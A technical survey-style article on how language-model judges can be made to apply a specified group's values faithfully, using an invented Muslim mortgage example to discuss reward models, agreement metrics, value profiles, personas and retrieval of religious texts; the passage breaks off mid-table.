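# Making language-model judges apply other people's values more faithfully

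## What it means for an AI judge to apply someone else's values

An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use such judges in place of human raters to compare systems, label data and produce the signal that trains other models. The judge's prompt normally contains a question, one or two candidate answers and an instruction on what counts as good. Everyone shares the same standard for a sum or a line of code, but not for a question about religion, family or politics, where the judge may be instructed to decide as Catholics, Brazilians or the regulars of an online forum would. The values the judge is told to apply are its assigned values, and the people who hold them are the members of the group.

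A judge told to apply a group's values can fail by applying its existing leanings or a stereotype of the group instead. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found that judges without such an instruction aren't neutral either, because they lean towards some groups.

### An invented example: the mortgage question

Suppose a Muslim user asks a chatbot whether to take an interest-bearing mortgage on a first home. Answer A advises against it, saying that Islam forbids riba (interest or usury) and that the user should keep renting and save until an interest-free option is available. Answer B says the mortgage is permissible because no interest-free loan is available locally and a family needs a settled home. The judge must choose between A and B as observant Sunni Muslims would.

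The user and the two answers are invented, but the dispute is real. In 1999 the European Council for Fatwa and Research issued a fatwa (a ruling on Islamic law) allowing Muslims in Europe who do not own a home to take out a mortgage. *A fatwa and its dialectics*, a field study in three Islamic centres in Stockholm, records conflicting opinions of it among both imams and mosque-goers. Kaja Borchgrevink, Marta Bivand Erdal and Ida Roland Birkvad, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) in 2022, describe a similar split in Norway. Almost everyone they spoke to thought the prohibition important, but some accepted a mortgage out of necessity while others refused one and rented. Participants of Pakistani background often accepted a mortgage, while those of Somali background more often refused.

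No statistics exist on how Muslim homeowners in Norway view riba, so the example uses invented numbers too. In it, 70 of 100 observant Sunni Muslims prefer answer A and 30 prefer B, while 80 of 100 people in the general public prefer B. This makes the question a distinctive case, meaning that the group departs from the general view and a generally good judge gets the group's preference wrong. A judge that follows the public picks B, while one that relies on a stereotype picks A. The second judge matches the majority of the group, but it may be too certain to account for the 30 who disagree.

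### How a verdict becomes training

Developers train models on verdicts like these, so a mistake affects more than the case being judged. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect preference data, typically pairs of answers with the better one marked, and use it to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant in which an AI judge, instead of a human rater, marks the better answer in the second step. Other developers leave out the reward model and use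 the judge's scores directly.

The recipe starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Lambert shows the difference with one prompt, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms. Models with this further training are called instruction-tuned. Either kind can serve as a judge, because a researcher can take the verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies, such as the letters A and B.

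The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives the two answers the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. This is why Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, treats a reward model's relative scores as what determines the result of training.

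Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded marks most probable. In the mortgage example, marks from members would place answer A about 0.85 above B, the gap at which A wins 70% of the time. If a judge that follows the general public supplies the marks instead, B wins 80% of the time and A ends up about 1.39 below it. The fitting procedure cannot detect the swap because its only input is the marks.

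Training then widens the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states that, in an idealised case, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(β × r), where β sets how far training may move the model from its starting point. Suppose the chatbot at first gives A and B equally often. After training on the unfaithful judge's marks, it gives B 80% of the time with β at 1, and more than 98% of the time with β at 3. Training on marks from real members would also exaggerate their preference (93% for A at β = 3), but A is the answer most members favour.

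Researchers have long expected trained models to take on their judges' faults, and *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training against written scoring criteria, treats this as a known drawback. Its remedy is to combine several judges, which reduces the effect of each one's quirks but not the biases they share. If all the available judges are biased in the same way about observant Muslims, adding more judges will not correct that bias.

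The most direct evidence comes from *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026). Kim and Choi had two small models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, which were scored by a judge that had been given a liking for one animal. The models never saw any text from the judge. Each model wrote eight lists per prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. Kim and Choi paired each run with an otherwise identical one whose judge liked a different animal. They tried 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animals, and discarded two. In 17 of the remaining 46, the trained model's own preference shifted detectably towards its judge's animal. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed.

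The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But transfer is hard to produce in their test, because lists of syllables and numbers have no visible connection with animals. A judge of mortgage answers scores text about the same subject on which its values are wrong, so those values presumably pass to the trained model much more easily. Judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers did pass those tendencies on.

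A reward model can also inherit values from the pretrained language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and some on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Faithful marks are therefore necessary but may not be enough to make a reward model faithful.

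### What counts as faithful

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability at issue steerable pluralism. A model has it if it can answer a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. The paper distinguishes this from Overton pluralism, where a model presents every reasonable answer, and from distributional pluralism, where a model gives each answer as often as some population does. On the mortgage question, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would explain both positions. A distributionally pluralistic model of observant Sunni Muslims would choose A 70% of the time. A steerable judge given the attribute "observant Sunni Muslims" must return the verdict that reflects it.

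People can disagree about which verdict fits a tradition's values. One could compare the verdict with the tradition's texts, and Sorensen and colleagues allow that some ethical frameworks may permit only one faithful answer to a dilemma. When the judge applies a population's values, they expect disagreement to remain. A more testable standard is agreement with the judgments that members actually make, including where members differ from the public and from each other, and a judge is faithful to the extent that it meets this standard. The drawback is that a jurist who thinks the 1999 fatwa is mistaken will not change his mind because a poll of mosque-goers supports it, and he may consider a judge that follows the poll unfaithful to Islam. Still, members' judgments can be collected and counted, while a judge that relies on the texts has to settle a question on which the scholars themselves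 are divided.

Most of the evidence relies on three measures of agreement. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the members' (or one member's). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits judges that give scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answer that members approved scores higher than a randomly chosen answer that they rejected, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the approved answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and the rejected ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the approved answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

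The third measure compares whole distributions of ratings, which averages can hide. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on five points. Both groups had the same mean, but the men sat in the middle of the scale while two of the women chose the lowest point and one the highest. To compare such patterns they use the earth mover's distance, or EMD: the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of points it has to travel. On a scale with K points the largest possible distance is K − 1, which gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

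s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

If a group splits evenly between points 1 and 2 on a five-point scale, and a judge puts all its probability on 2, half of that probability has to move by one point to match the group. The EMD is therefore 0.5, and s = 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. The score looks high for a judge that gave no probability to the answer half the group chose, because that answer was only one point away. If the judge had put everything on point 5, s would have been 0.125.

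The measure can also favor judges that spread their probability widely, even if they ignore the text. This matters when comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones, because base models tend to spread their probability this way. Suppose half of a group rates a text 1 and the other half rates it 5. A judge that gives each of the five ratings 20% whatever the text says scores 0.8, while a judge that puts all its probability on 1, and so agrees with half the group, scores 0.5. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also check how often a judge's most likely rating is the group's most common one, a test that ignores spread.

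### Three checks on any improvement

A judge's score should be compared with that of the same judge with no values assigned, because a good score does not by itself show that the judge has taken on the assigned values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a prompt can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the people it names, and they call for comparing the answers with and without the prompt against the same human evidence. Elle tried three ways of telling reward models which group to answer for, and most of the models agreed with the group better when given none of these instructions.

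Beating that baseline is still weak evidence, because a judge can be wrong in two ways. It can misread the text, which lowers its agreement with every group, or it can miss how one group differs from the others. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests on workplace emails, judges gave politeness an average rating of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people averaged 0.58. Naming a group tended to raise the ratings, and agreement rose. But only 5 of 11 group profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differs from the average.

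Two further checks deal with this. The first compares the judge with one given another group's data. Examples from any group may teach a judge what the task looks like, so only the advantage of the right group's examples over the wrong group's is evidence that the judge has learned that group's values. The second tests whether the judge improves on distinctive cases, where general good sense gives the wrong answer. Wu and Bodhwani would add questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way, since a judge that invents a difference there is relying on a stereotype.

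In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran versions of all three checks for individuals rather than groups. Their 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either answer or neither. The judge had to predict a person's new judgments from up to eight of their earlier ones. In some versions it also saw the person's reasons or a log of their clicks.

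| Check | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples → the person's own examples | 45.2% → 48.0% | 49.6% → 51.0% |
| Another person's examples → the person's own | 45.0% → 47.7% | 47.1% → 51.5% |
| Cases where the person departs from the consensus | 36.7% | 36.0% |

The first two gains are real but modest. They are averages over many set-ups, and the best set-up gained 9.9 points over the judge with no examples. The last row is the hardest to interpret. He and colleagues stress that a rule that always predicts the consensus would, by definition, score zero on those cases, but a blind guess among three options would be right 33% of the time, and the judge did only slightly better than that.

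### Where the fault might lie

The proposed remedies rest on rival explanations of why judges fall short. The instructions may be too vague, in which case the judge needs a fuller account of a group's values than its name, much like the profiles that *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test for reward models, builds from people's answers to the World Values Survey. If the judge lacks the relevant texts, a search could supply the fatwa and criticism of it before the judge rules on the mortgage. Texts may not be enough, and the judge may also need examples of how members themselves decide. Some researchers suspect the training that turns a base model into an assistant, so they use the base model as the judge. If the model has learned too little from the community's own judgments, the remedy is to fine-tune it, changing its weights through further training. Finally, the problem may be fitting one reward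 model to everybody, which Halpern and colleagues describe as collapsing conflicting judgments into a single collective preference. The remedy would then be to give each group its own reward model.

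## Better written descriptions of the values

The simplest remedy is to give the judge a clear and sufficiently detailed description of what the group values. The phrase "observant Sunni Muslims", for example, doesn't specify how the group weighs the ban on interest against a family's need for a home. If the judge is capable enough and its instructions are the only problem, a better description will fix it without retraining the model.

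Giving a model only a group's name has worked poorly, which supports this view. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate how polite or offensive texts were. Most models' ratings were closer to those of White participants than to those of Asian or Black participants. Naming a group in the prompt did not reliably bring the ratings closer to that group's, and sometimes moved them further away. Occhipinti and colleagues found similarly mixed results for judges.

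### How much a profile helps

The best evidence for fuller descriptions comes from *EVALUESTEER*, which tests whether a judge can pick the answer that suits a particular user. It draws 18 value profiles, as varied as possible, from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. It turns each profile's survey answers into about 200 plain sentences, such as "God is not important in my life", and combines each profile with 16 sets of style preferences: long or short answers, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, warm or cold.

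To build the cases, the developers matched 24 survey statements with questions that real users had put to chatbots, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, one leaning toward the survey statement and one leaning against it, without quoting it. It then rewrote both answers in all 16 styles. In four of every six comparisons, the answers differ in values, and the correct choice is the one that fits the profile. In the other two, both answers take the same side, and the correct choice is the one in the preferred style.

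The six judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, were four prompted language models (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two Skywork reward models. The best judge chose correctly 42% of the time with no profile and about 75% with a full one. When the prompt contained only the statements relevant to the case, accuracy exceeded 99%.

The full profile already contains those relevant statements, so the difficulty seems to be finding the one sentence that matters among 200. When the prompt described the user's values, GPT-4.1-Mini scored 5 to 6 points higher if it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, and Qwen scored 2 to 4 points higher. The other two prompted judges did not improve. One user cared little about God but held traditional views on raising children. GPT-4.1-Mini chose a faith-affirming answer for this user when it answered immediately, but a more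 secular one when it first listed the user's relevant values.

### What the 99% leaves out

The near-perfect score is largely due to how the developers selected the cases. They kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 made every choice correctly when given only the relevant statements. This was a sensible way to remove confusing answers, but it also removed cases where the values are clear and the verdict is still hard. The mortgage question could be such a case, since Muslims who agree on the prohibition still disagree about the verdict.

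The large number of comparisons is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from multiplying a few ingredients:

18 value profiles × 16 style profiles × 24 conversations × 4 style families × 6 pairings = 165,888

Each conversation therefore appears in 6,912 comparisons, and a judge that misreads one question can repeat the mistake thousands of times.

The developers also derived the correct answers from the profiles instead of having group members choose them. Human checkers judged 98.6% of a sample of these answers valid, but the developers acknowledge that people's preferences sometimes contradict their stated values. A judge could therefore get a perfect score by working out what someone with certain values should prefer, yet fail to match members' actual preferences, as a faithful judge must.

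The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. Guessing would score 50%, so the first eight points of the rise from 42% only bring the judge up to chance. The starting point was much higher in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). For each user's question, Gemini 3 Flash (released in late 2025) wrote one answer that met the user's personal criteria and another that avoided them. The best judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% on one group of topics with no information about the user. Human raters had also given the rejected answers lower marks for general helpfulness, about 4.4 out of 5 against 4.9, which probably made some of them easy to spot. A score of 75% is therefore no evidence of steering in this test, though it is good evidence in the test where the judge started at 42%.

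A deeper problem with supplying only the relevant statements is that someone has to choose them. This is easy when the question is whether family matters. But for the mortgage, the relevant statement might be "I would rather rent than pay interest", and whoever picks that statement for the group has already made most of the judgment.

### Style against values

Features of an answer that have nothing to do with values may also influence a judge more than the description does. *EVALUESTEER* includes pairs in which one answer fits the user's values but not their preferred style, and the other does the reverse. When the prompt did not say which should take priority, the six judges and reward models favored style by an average of 32.83 percentage points. The gap was largest, at 46.6 points, for the Skywork reward model built on Qwen 3.

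The judge still favored style over values when the developers cut the profile from four statements about style and 200 about values to four of each, with at least one relevant value among them. The difficulty of using 200 statements therefore does not fully explain the preference for style. Telling the judge to put values first improved accuracy, so part of the remedy is to state that priority explicitly. Otherwise, a judge applying a religious group's values may reward a warm, well-phrased answer that the group's members would reject.

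The developers also measured the judges' leanings with no profile in the prompt. All six preferred answers that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, but they differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Most also preferred long, formal and difficult answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. The secular lean did not disappear when the prompt contained a profile, but it had little effect on accuracy, which was only 1 to 2 points higher for users with secular values than for the rest.

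### Profiles inferred from past judgments

A language model can write a description of someone's values from their past ratings instead of a survey. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one model, the encoder, receives some of a person's ratings and writes a profile listing values that would explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, the decoder, receives this profile and a new text, and gives a probability for each rating the person might choose. The decoder never sees the earlier ratings, so anything it gains from them has to come through the profile.

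The best encoder was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which only needed a prompt. The decoder was Gemma 2 9B, a base model that Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned on half the raters and tested on the other half. Both models date from 2024.

To measure how much a profile contributes, they trained another decoder with no information about the rater and compared the two on new ratings:

usable information = average of [log p(rating | text, profile) − log p(rating | text)]

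Suppose the decoder gives a person's actual rating a probability of 0.50 without a profile, 0.60 with the profile, and 0.65 with the person's earlier ratings shown directly as examples. The profile then adds ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 and the examples add ln(0.65/0.50) = 0.26, so the profile keeps about 70% of the usable information in the examples.

The real figure was above 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgments. The raw examples predicted best, and profiles generally came second. Demographic details added little except on political opinions, where they did better than the profiles because party affiliation strongly predicts a person's answers.

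A profile loses some information, but people can read and correct it. Sorensen and colleagues checked that the decoder responds to what the profile means. For choosing not to get a vaccine, the decoder put a 92% probability on the rating "moral" when given a profile about individual liberty, and 94% on "immoral" when given one about the collective good. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions like these, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

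They also sorted raters into clusters that share a single profile. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on political opinions, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. The toxicity clusters cut across all the demographic groups. This suggests giving a judge several profiles for one community. In the invented example, the 70 Muslims who reject the mortgage might need one profile and the 30 who accept it another.

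These results support better prompts less strongly than they seem to. The decoder was fine-tuned to use profiles, so a judge that is only prompted may benefit less from them. In the moral judgments dataset, each "rater" is an abstract value, right or duty rather than a person. Different sets of values can also explain the same ratings, so the encoder may pick the wrong set.

### Personas built from survey answers

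*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models without this extra training. The models date from late 2025 and 2026 and include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models. Each persona starts from one real respondent's answers to ten World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion and authority. A language model turns each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The model under test then answers 35 other survey questions as that person, and averaging the answers across many personas gives a prediction for the whole country.

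The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual country means, as a share of the length of the answer scale. An error of 0.108 is about one point on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Instruction to the model | Ten countries | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a typical human | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Country named | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.170 |
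| Demographic persona | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| Value persona | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

Naming the country improved predictions for Ghana and Jordan but made those for Iceland worse than naming no country. Value personas did best in all ten countries and shrank the gap in error between Jordan and the United Kingdom from 0.089 to 0.039. They also did much better than raw examples of the same respondents' survey answers. This seems to contradict the ranking in Sorensen and colleagues, but their decoder had been fine-tuned to use examples, while these models were only prompted.

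Abels and colleagues also found that errors were smaller when each sentence blocked the obvious stereotype as well as pushing the model towards the respondent's answer. For example, a sentence could make clear that someone who opposes homosexuality need not be conservative about everything else. Anyone describing a religious group to a judge could likewise say both where members fit the usual picture and where they don't.

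The personas still produced less varied answers than real people give. Abels and colleagues corrected this with a formula that spreads out the probabilities while keeping the average answer the same:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(k))

Here p(k) is the model's probability for option k, and r(k) is that option's position on the scale. Raising T flattens the distribution, and β then shifts it to restore the original average. The spread of the corrected answers was much closer to that of human answers. But the method cannot help a judge that chooses between two answers, because with only two options the average determines both probabilities. If a judge gives answer A 95% when only 70% of members prefer it, the correction leaves the probability at 95%.

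Abels and colleagues caution that accurate predictions for a population do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. Their models answered survey questions, a different task from judging a chatbot's replies. Some test questions were also close to the persona questions. For example, one was about the importance of religion in a person's life, when the persona already covered the importance of God.

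### When the written standard changes

Another way to tell whether a judge uses its description is to change the description and count how many verdicts change with it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The judges had to decide whether users' requests were safe under a written policy.

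Leaving out the policy made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests the judges had been relying on their training. When the researchers rewrote the policy so that some verdicts should be reversed, the judges changed only about a third as many as they should have.

Most of the judges were able to apply a new rule, even an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The judges also followed the rewritten safety policies much better when the prompt asked them to sort the requests into "class 1" and "class 2" and never mentioned safety. The word "safe" apparently made them return to the standard they learned in training. A judge for a religious community might do better if its prompt avoided words like "harmful" or "appropriate", although the study did not test this. Safety is probably an extreme case, since developers train models to stick to their safety standards.

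Models may show the same resistance with other values. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 345 dilemmas from fields such as medicine and business. Each dilemma came with descriptions of characters' values, and the model had to say whether a character would find an action acceptable. The more strongly a model already favored one value, the harder it was to steer towards the opposing one. The correlation was modest (−0.243), and among the five model families examined, it was statistically significant only for Qwen and Llama.

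The models in *CLASH* did well when the character had a clear priority, and GPT-5 answered about 95% of these cases correctly. When the character held two values equally and the right answer was "ambiguous", GPT-5 scored 24% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%. A judge that makes this mistake will give a firm verdict when the group is undecided.

Trained reward models may be even harder to steer with text. In tests run mostly in the third quarter of 2024, Elle examined seven open reward models published around 2023. Naming the target group mostly failed to help, and it changed the models' agreement with that group only slightly (effect sizes of 0.064 to 0.148). Two of the models became more likely to reward stereotyped text. The prompts included a demographic trait but no description of values, so the result is stronger evidence against group labels than against full descriptions. But Ma and colleagues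 also report that pasting a user's history into standard reward models lowers their accuracy, which they attribute to training on questions and answers alone.

Even a judge that follows its instructions closely has to decide what to do when two of them conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied lists of principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between answers. They applied each list in two ways. In one, a judge read the whole list and gave a verdict. In the other, a model applied the principles one at a time, and the majority decided the verdict. The two methods agreed on only 73% of cases, just under halfway between chance and full agreement.

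The principles were also open to interpretation. Different models, released between 2024 and 2026, agreed 73% of the time on which answer a given principle favored, while the same model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Rewriting weak principles using cases where they had led to the wrong answer raised the agreement between the two methods to 78%.

In the mortgage case, a list of values might include both "avoid paying interest" and "give your family a settled home". Each fairly describes what observant Muslims value, but the list leaves the choice between A and B to the judge. A better description would specify when necessity overrides the prohibition on interest, which is what supporters and critics of the 1999 fatwa disagree about.

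## Retrieving a tradition's authoritative texts

The rule missing from the mortgage judge's instructions is in the 1999 fatwa, which permits a mortgage when the house is for the buyer's own household and the buyer has no other house and no means of buying one without the loan. A profile built from survey answers doesn't include this rule, and the judge may have learned it badly or not at all in training. Retrieval can supply it by searching a collection of the tradition's texts for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt.

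The best argument for retrieval is that it copies how many religious people settle religious questions. A Muslim who is unsure about a mortgage may consult a text, or a scholar who knows the texts, and is unlikely to think a survey of neighbours could answer the question. Citations also let anyone check the result. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant built on this principle. It reports that in mid-2025 ChatGPT was telling users to wash their knees before prayer, a practice found in no Quranic verse, no hadith (a report of what the Prophet said or did) and no school of Islamic law. A system that had to cite a passage for every ruling would have found none to support this advice.

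### From the library to the verdict

Someone first has to choose the corpus, the collection of texts that the system may search. Ansari searches the Quran, collections of hadith, an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages and an encyclopedia of Quranic commentary. None of these is a collection of recent fatwas, so a judge model asked about a mortgage would probably find the ban on interest and miss the 1999 exception. *FARSIQA* (Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) presents a Persian system with 735,000 documents, many of them from Shia sources such as WikiShia and ImamatPedia. These would be a poor basis for a verdict on behalf of Sunni Muslims. The Arabic system *Fanar 2.0* (2026) now sends each Islamic question to one of nine specialised handlers, such as those for legal reasoning, Quranic passages and inheritance calculations.

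The system then cuts the texts into passages short enough to search and to fit in a prompt. FARSIQA cuts at paragraph breaks, and at sentence breaks when a paragraph is too long, producing about 1.7 million passages. A cut can separate a rule from its exception. If a fatwa restates the ban on interest in one paragraph and makes an exception for a first home in the next, the search may return only the ban. In its question-and-answer sources, FARSIQA avoids a similar loss of context by repeating the user's question at the top of every piece of the answer.

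FARSIQA searches for passages in two ways. One search matches keywords. The other turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli trained the second search on 24,000 examples from Islamic texts, but it still missed most of the relevant passages. Its top three results contained 12.9% of them, up from 11.1% before the training, and its top ten contained 21.3%. The test was hard because many questions needed two separate passages. The mortgage question also needs two, since the judge must see both the prohibition and the exception.

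The system next merges the two lists of results. FARSIQA uses reciprocal rank fusion, which rewards passages that rank high in either list and especially those that appear in both:

score = sum over the lists of 1 / (60 + rank)

The usual constant is 60. Suppose the search by meaning returns a general passage on riba, then the 1999 fatwa, then a second passage on riba. The keyword search returns a third passage on riba, then the first and second. It misses the fatwa, which uses the words "usury" and "home loan" instead. The two passages that appear in both lists score 0.0325 and 0.0317. The third riba passage scores 1/61 = 0.0164 and the fatwa 1/62 = 0.0161. If the system keeps three passages, the judge receives three on the prohibition and none on the exception. The formula doesn't measure whether observant Sunni Muslims accept a passage as authoritative.

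Finally, the judge reads the passages and gives a verdict with citations. Even with the right passages, it needs a rule for handling disagreement within the tradition. Ansari's instructions are to present the main positions fairly, not to pass off minority opinions as mainstream, and not to declare any legitimate position definitively correct. That is sensible for an assistant, but a judge that must choose between answers A and B cannot leave the question open.

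A judge given the wrong passages will probably follow them. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Culture Within* with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a present at once. Three open models chose between two courses of action, one of which fitted a documented norm for the country. When told only the country, the models chose the action that fitted the norm 76% to 87% of the time. Adding the norm to the prompt raised this to between 93% and 98%, while adding its opposite lowered it to between 29% and 44%, worse than guessing.

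The models had not lost their knowledge of the country. In a free-form version of the test, Arif and colleagues blocked Llama 3.1 8B from using the false norm while it wrote its answer. The share of answers that fitted the documented norm rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt contained no norm. Further training on examples with false norms also made the models much more resistant. Without such training, a ruling from the wrong school of law could mislead a language-model judge in the same way, since it would be a confident statement on the right subject but false for the group being represented.

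Searching more than once can correct some of these failures. FARSIQA lists the facts that an answer requires, checks which are missing from the passages it has found, and writes new searches for them, for up to three rounds. In the mortgage case, a first round might find the prohibition and a second might look for exceptions in cases of need. But this only works if the system recognises that an exception might exist. It also costs money. At about $0.10 per verdict, the price of an Ansari conversation, labelling 100,000 pairs of answers to train a reward model would cost $10,000.

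### What retrieval improves

Retrieval helps models answer factual questions about a tradition. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) compared three set-ups on 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. The small model Qwen3 4B answered 21.9% correctly on its own, 38.9% when given Quranic verses found by a single search, and 48.9% when it could search repeatedly and read verses before answering. But the researchers kept only questions with a single answer grounded in the texts and left disputed ones for later work, so they would have excluded the mortgage question.

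Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli compared FARSIQA with a simpler system that searched once and then answered, using 800 test questions and a language model to grade the answers. FARSIQA's answers were correct 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the simpler system. It also declined 97% of questions outside its subject, such as the meaning of the Japanese flag, while the simpler system declined 57%. The share of answers fully supported by the retrieved passages was almost the same, at 81.6% for FARSIQA and 80.4% for the simpler system, so almost a fifth of FARSIQA's answers still contained something the passages did not support. Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli call this last measure faithfulness, but it measures whether answers agree with the passages, not whether they agree with the tradition's members.

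In an earlier study, *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Quranic Studies*, Khalila, Nasution and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models a book describing the Quran's 114 chapters and tested them on 20 of the chapters. People with knowledge of Quranic studies rated the answers from 1 to 5. Larger models generally did better, though the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.62 for keeping to the retrieved text and 4.86 for relevance. The raters were checking the answers against the book, which covers matters such as why a chapter has its name, and people who agree about these can still disagree about whether mortgages are allowed.

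Ansari offers evidence from real use. Between June 2023 and March 2026 it handled more than 140,000 conversations, and about 84% of the users who gave feedback were positive. In a trial during Ramadan, human raters found no invented content in its answers to 34 questions. The larger tests are less flattering:

| Test | Ansari | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge, all topics | 94.2% | 93.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
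| Islamic knowledge, law only | 87.2% | 89.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Legal reasoning, correct answers | 64.5% | 67.7% (GPT-5) |
| Legal reasoning, answers with invented content | 21.4% | 21.3% (GPT-5) |
| Legal reasoning, false premises challenged | 96.1% | 82.4% (GPT-5) |

The last three rows come from *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), in which OpenAI's o3 graded answers against reference answers. Ansari was much better than GPT-5 at objecting when a question rested on a false claim, but no better at legal reasoning. The systems differ in their models and instructions as well as in retrieval, so the table doesn't show how much retrieval contributed. The results still suggest that access to the texts is not enough to apply them well, as the mortgage judge must.

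Instructions alone can also produce gains that one might credit to retrieval. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tested 14 models on 120 scenarios about Christian belief and pastoral care, with no retrieved texts. Without special instructions, the models averaged 87.2 out of 100. General guidance on citing carefully, respecting the user's choices and referring people in danger to human help raised the average to 91.1. Adding the user's own tradition or preferences left it almost unchanged at 90.9, but in the 16 scenarios that required accuracy about a named tradition, this addition raised the average from 90.1 to 91.2. Evaluators should therefore compare a retrieval system for a religious group with a well-instructed model, not just with an uninstructed one.

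Chao's scores come from a panel of three AI judges, and no human reviewers have checked them yet. As a substitute, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers from different churches, including a Southern Baptist and a Roman Catholic. These simulated reviewers scored the answers lower than the panel did in 92% of comparisons. The gap averaged 6.5 points for uninstructed models and 9.0 for those with general guidance. If that 2.5-point difference held for the whole test, it would remove more than half of the four-point gain. But the simulated reviewers may be stereotypes, so the check cannot show what real church members would think.

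### What is known about agreement with members

The closest evidence on a tradition's members comes from a system that retrieves descriptions of people instead of doctrine. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) used the answers of 97,221 respondents to the World Values Survey. A language model summarized each respondent's values and, separately, their demographic details. To predict how a new person would answer a question in a different survey, the system found the 100 respondents with the most similar demographic details. A second model then picked the best three, and the system added their value summaries to the prompt.

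The test covered six regional surveys. Seo and colleagues reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| Survey region | No information | Person's demographic details | ValuesRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| United States | 60.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
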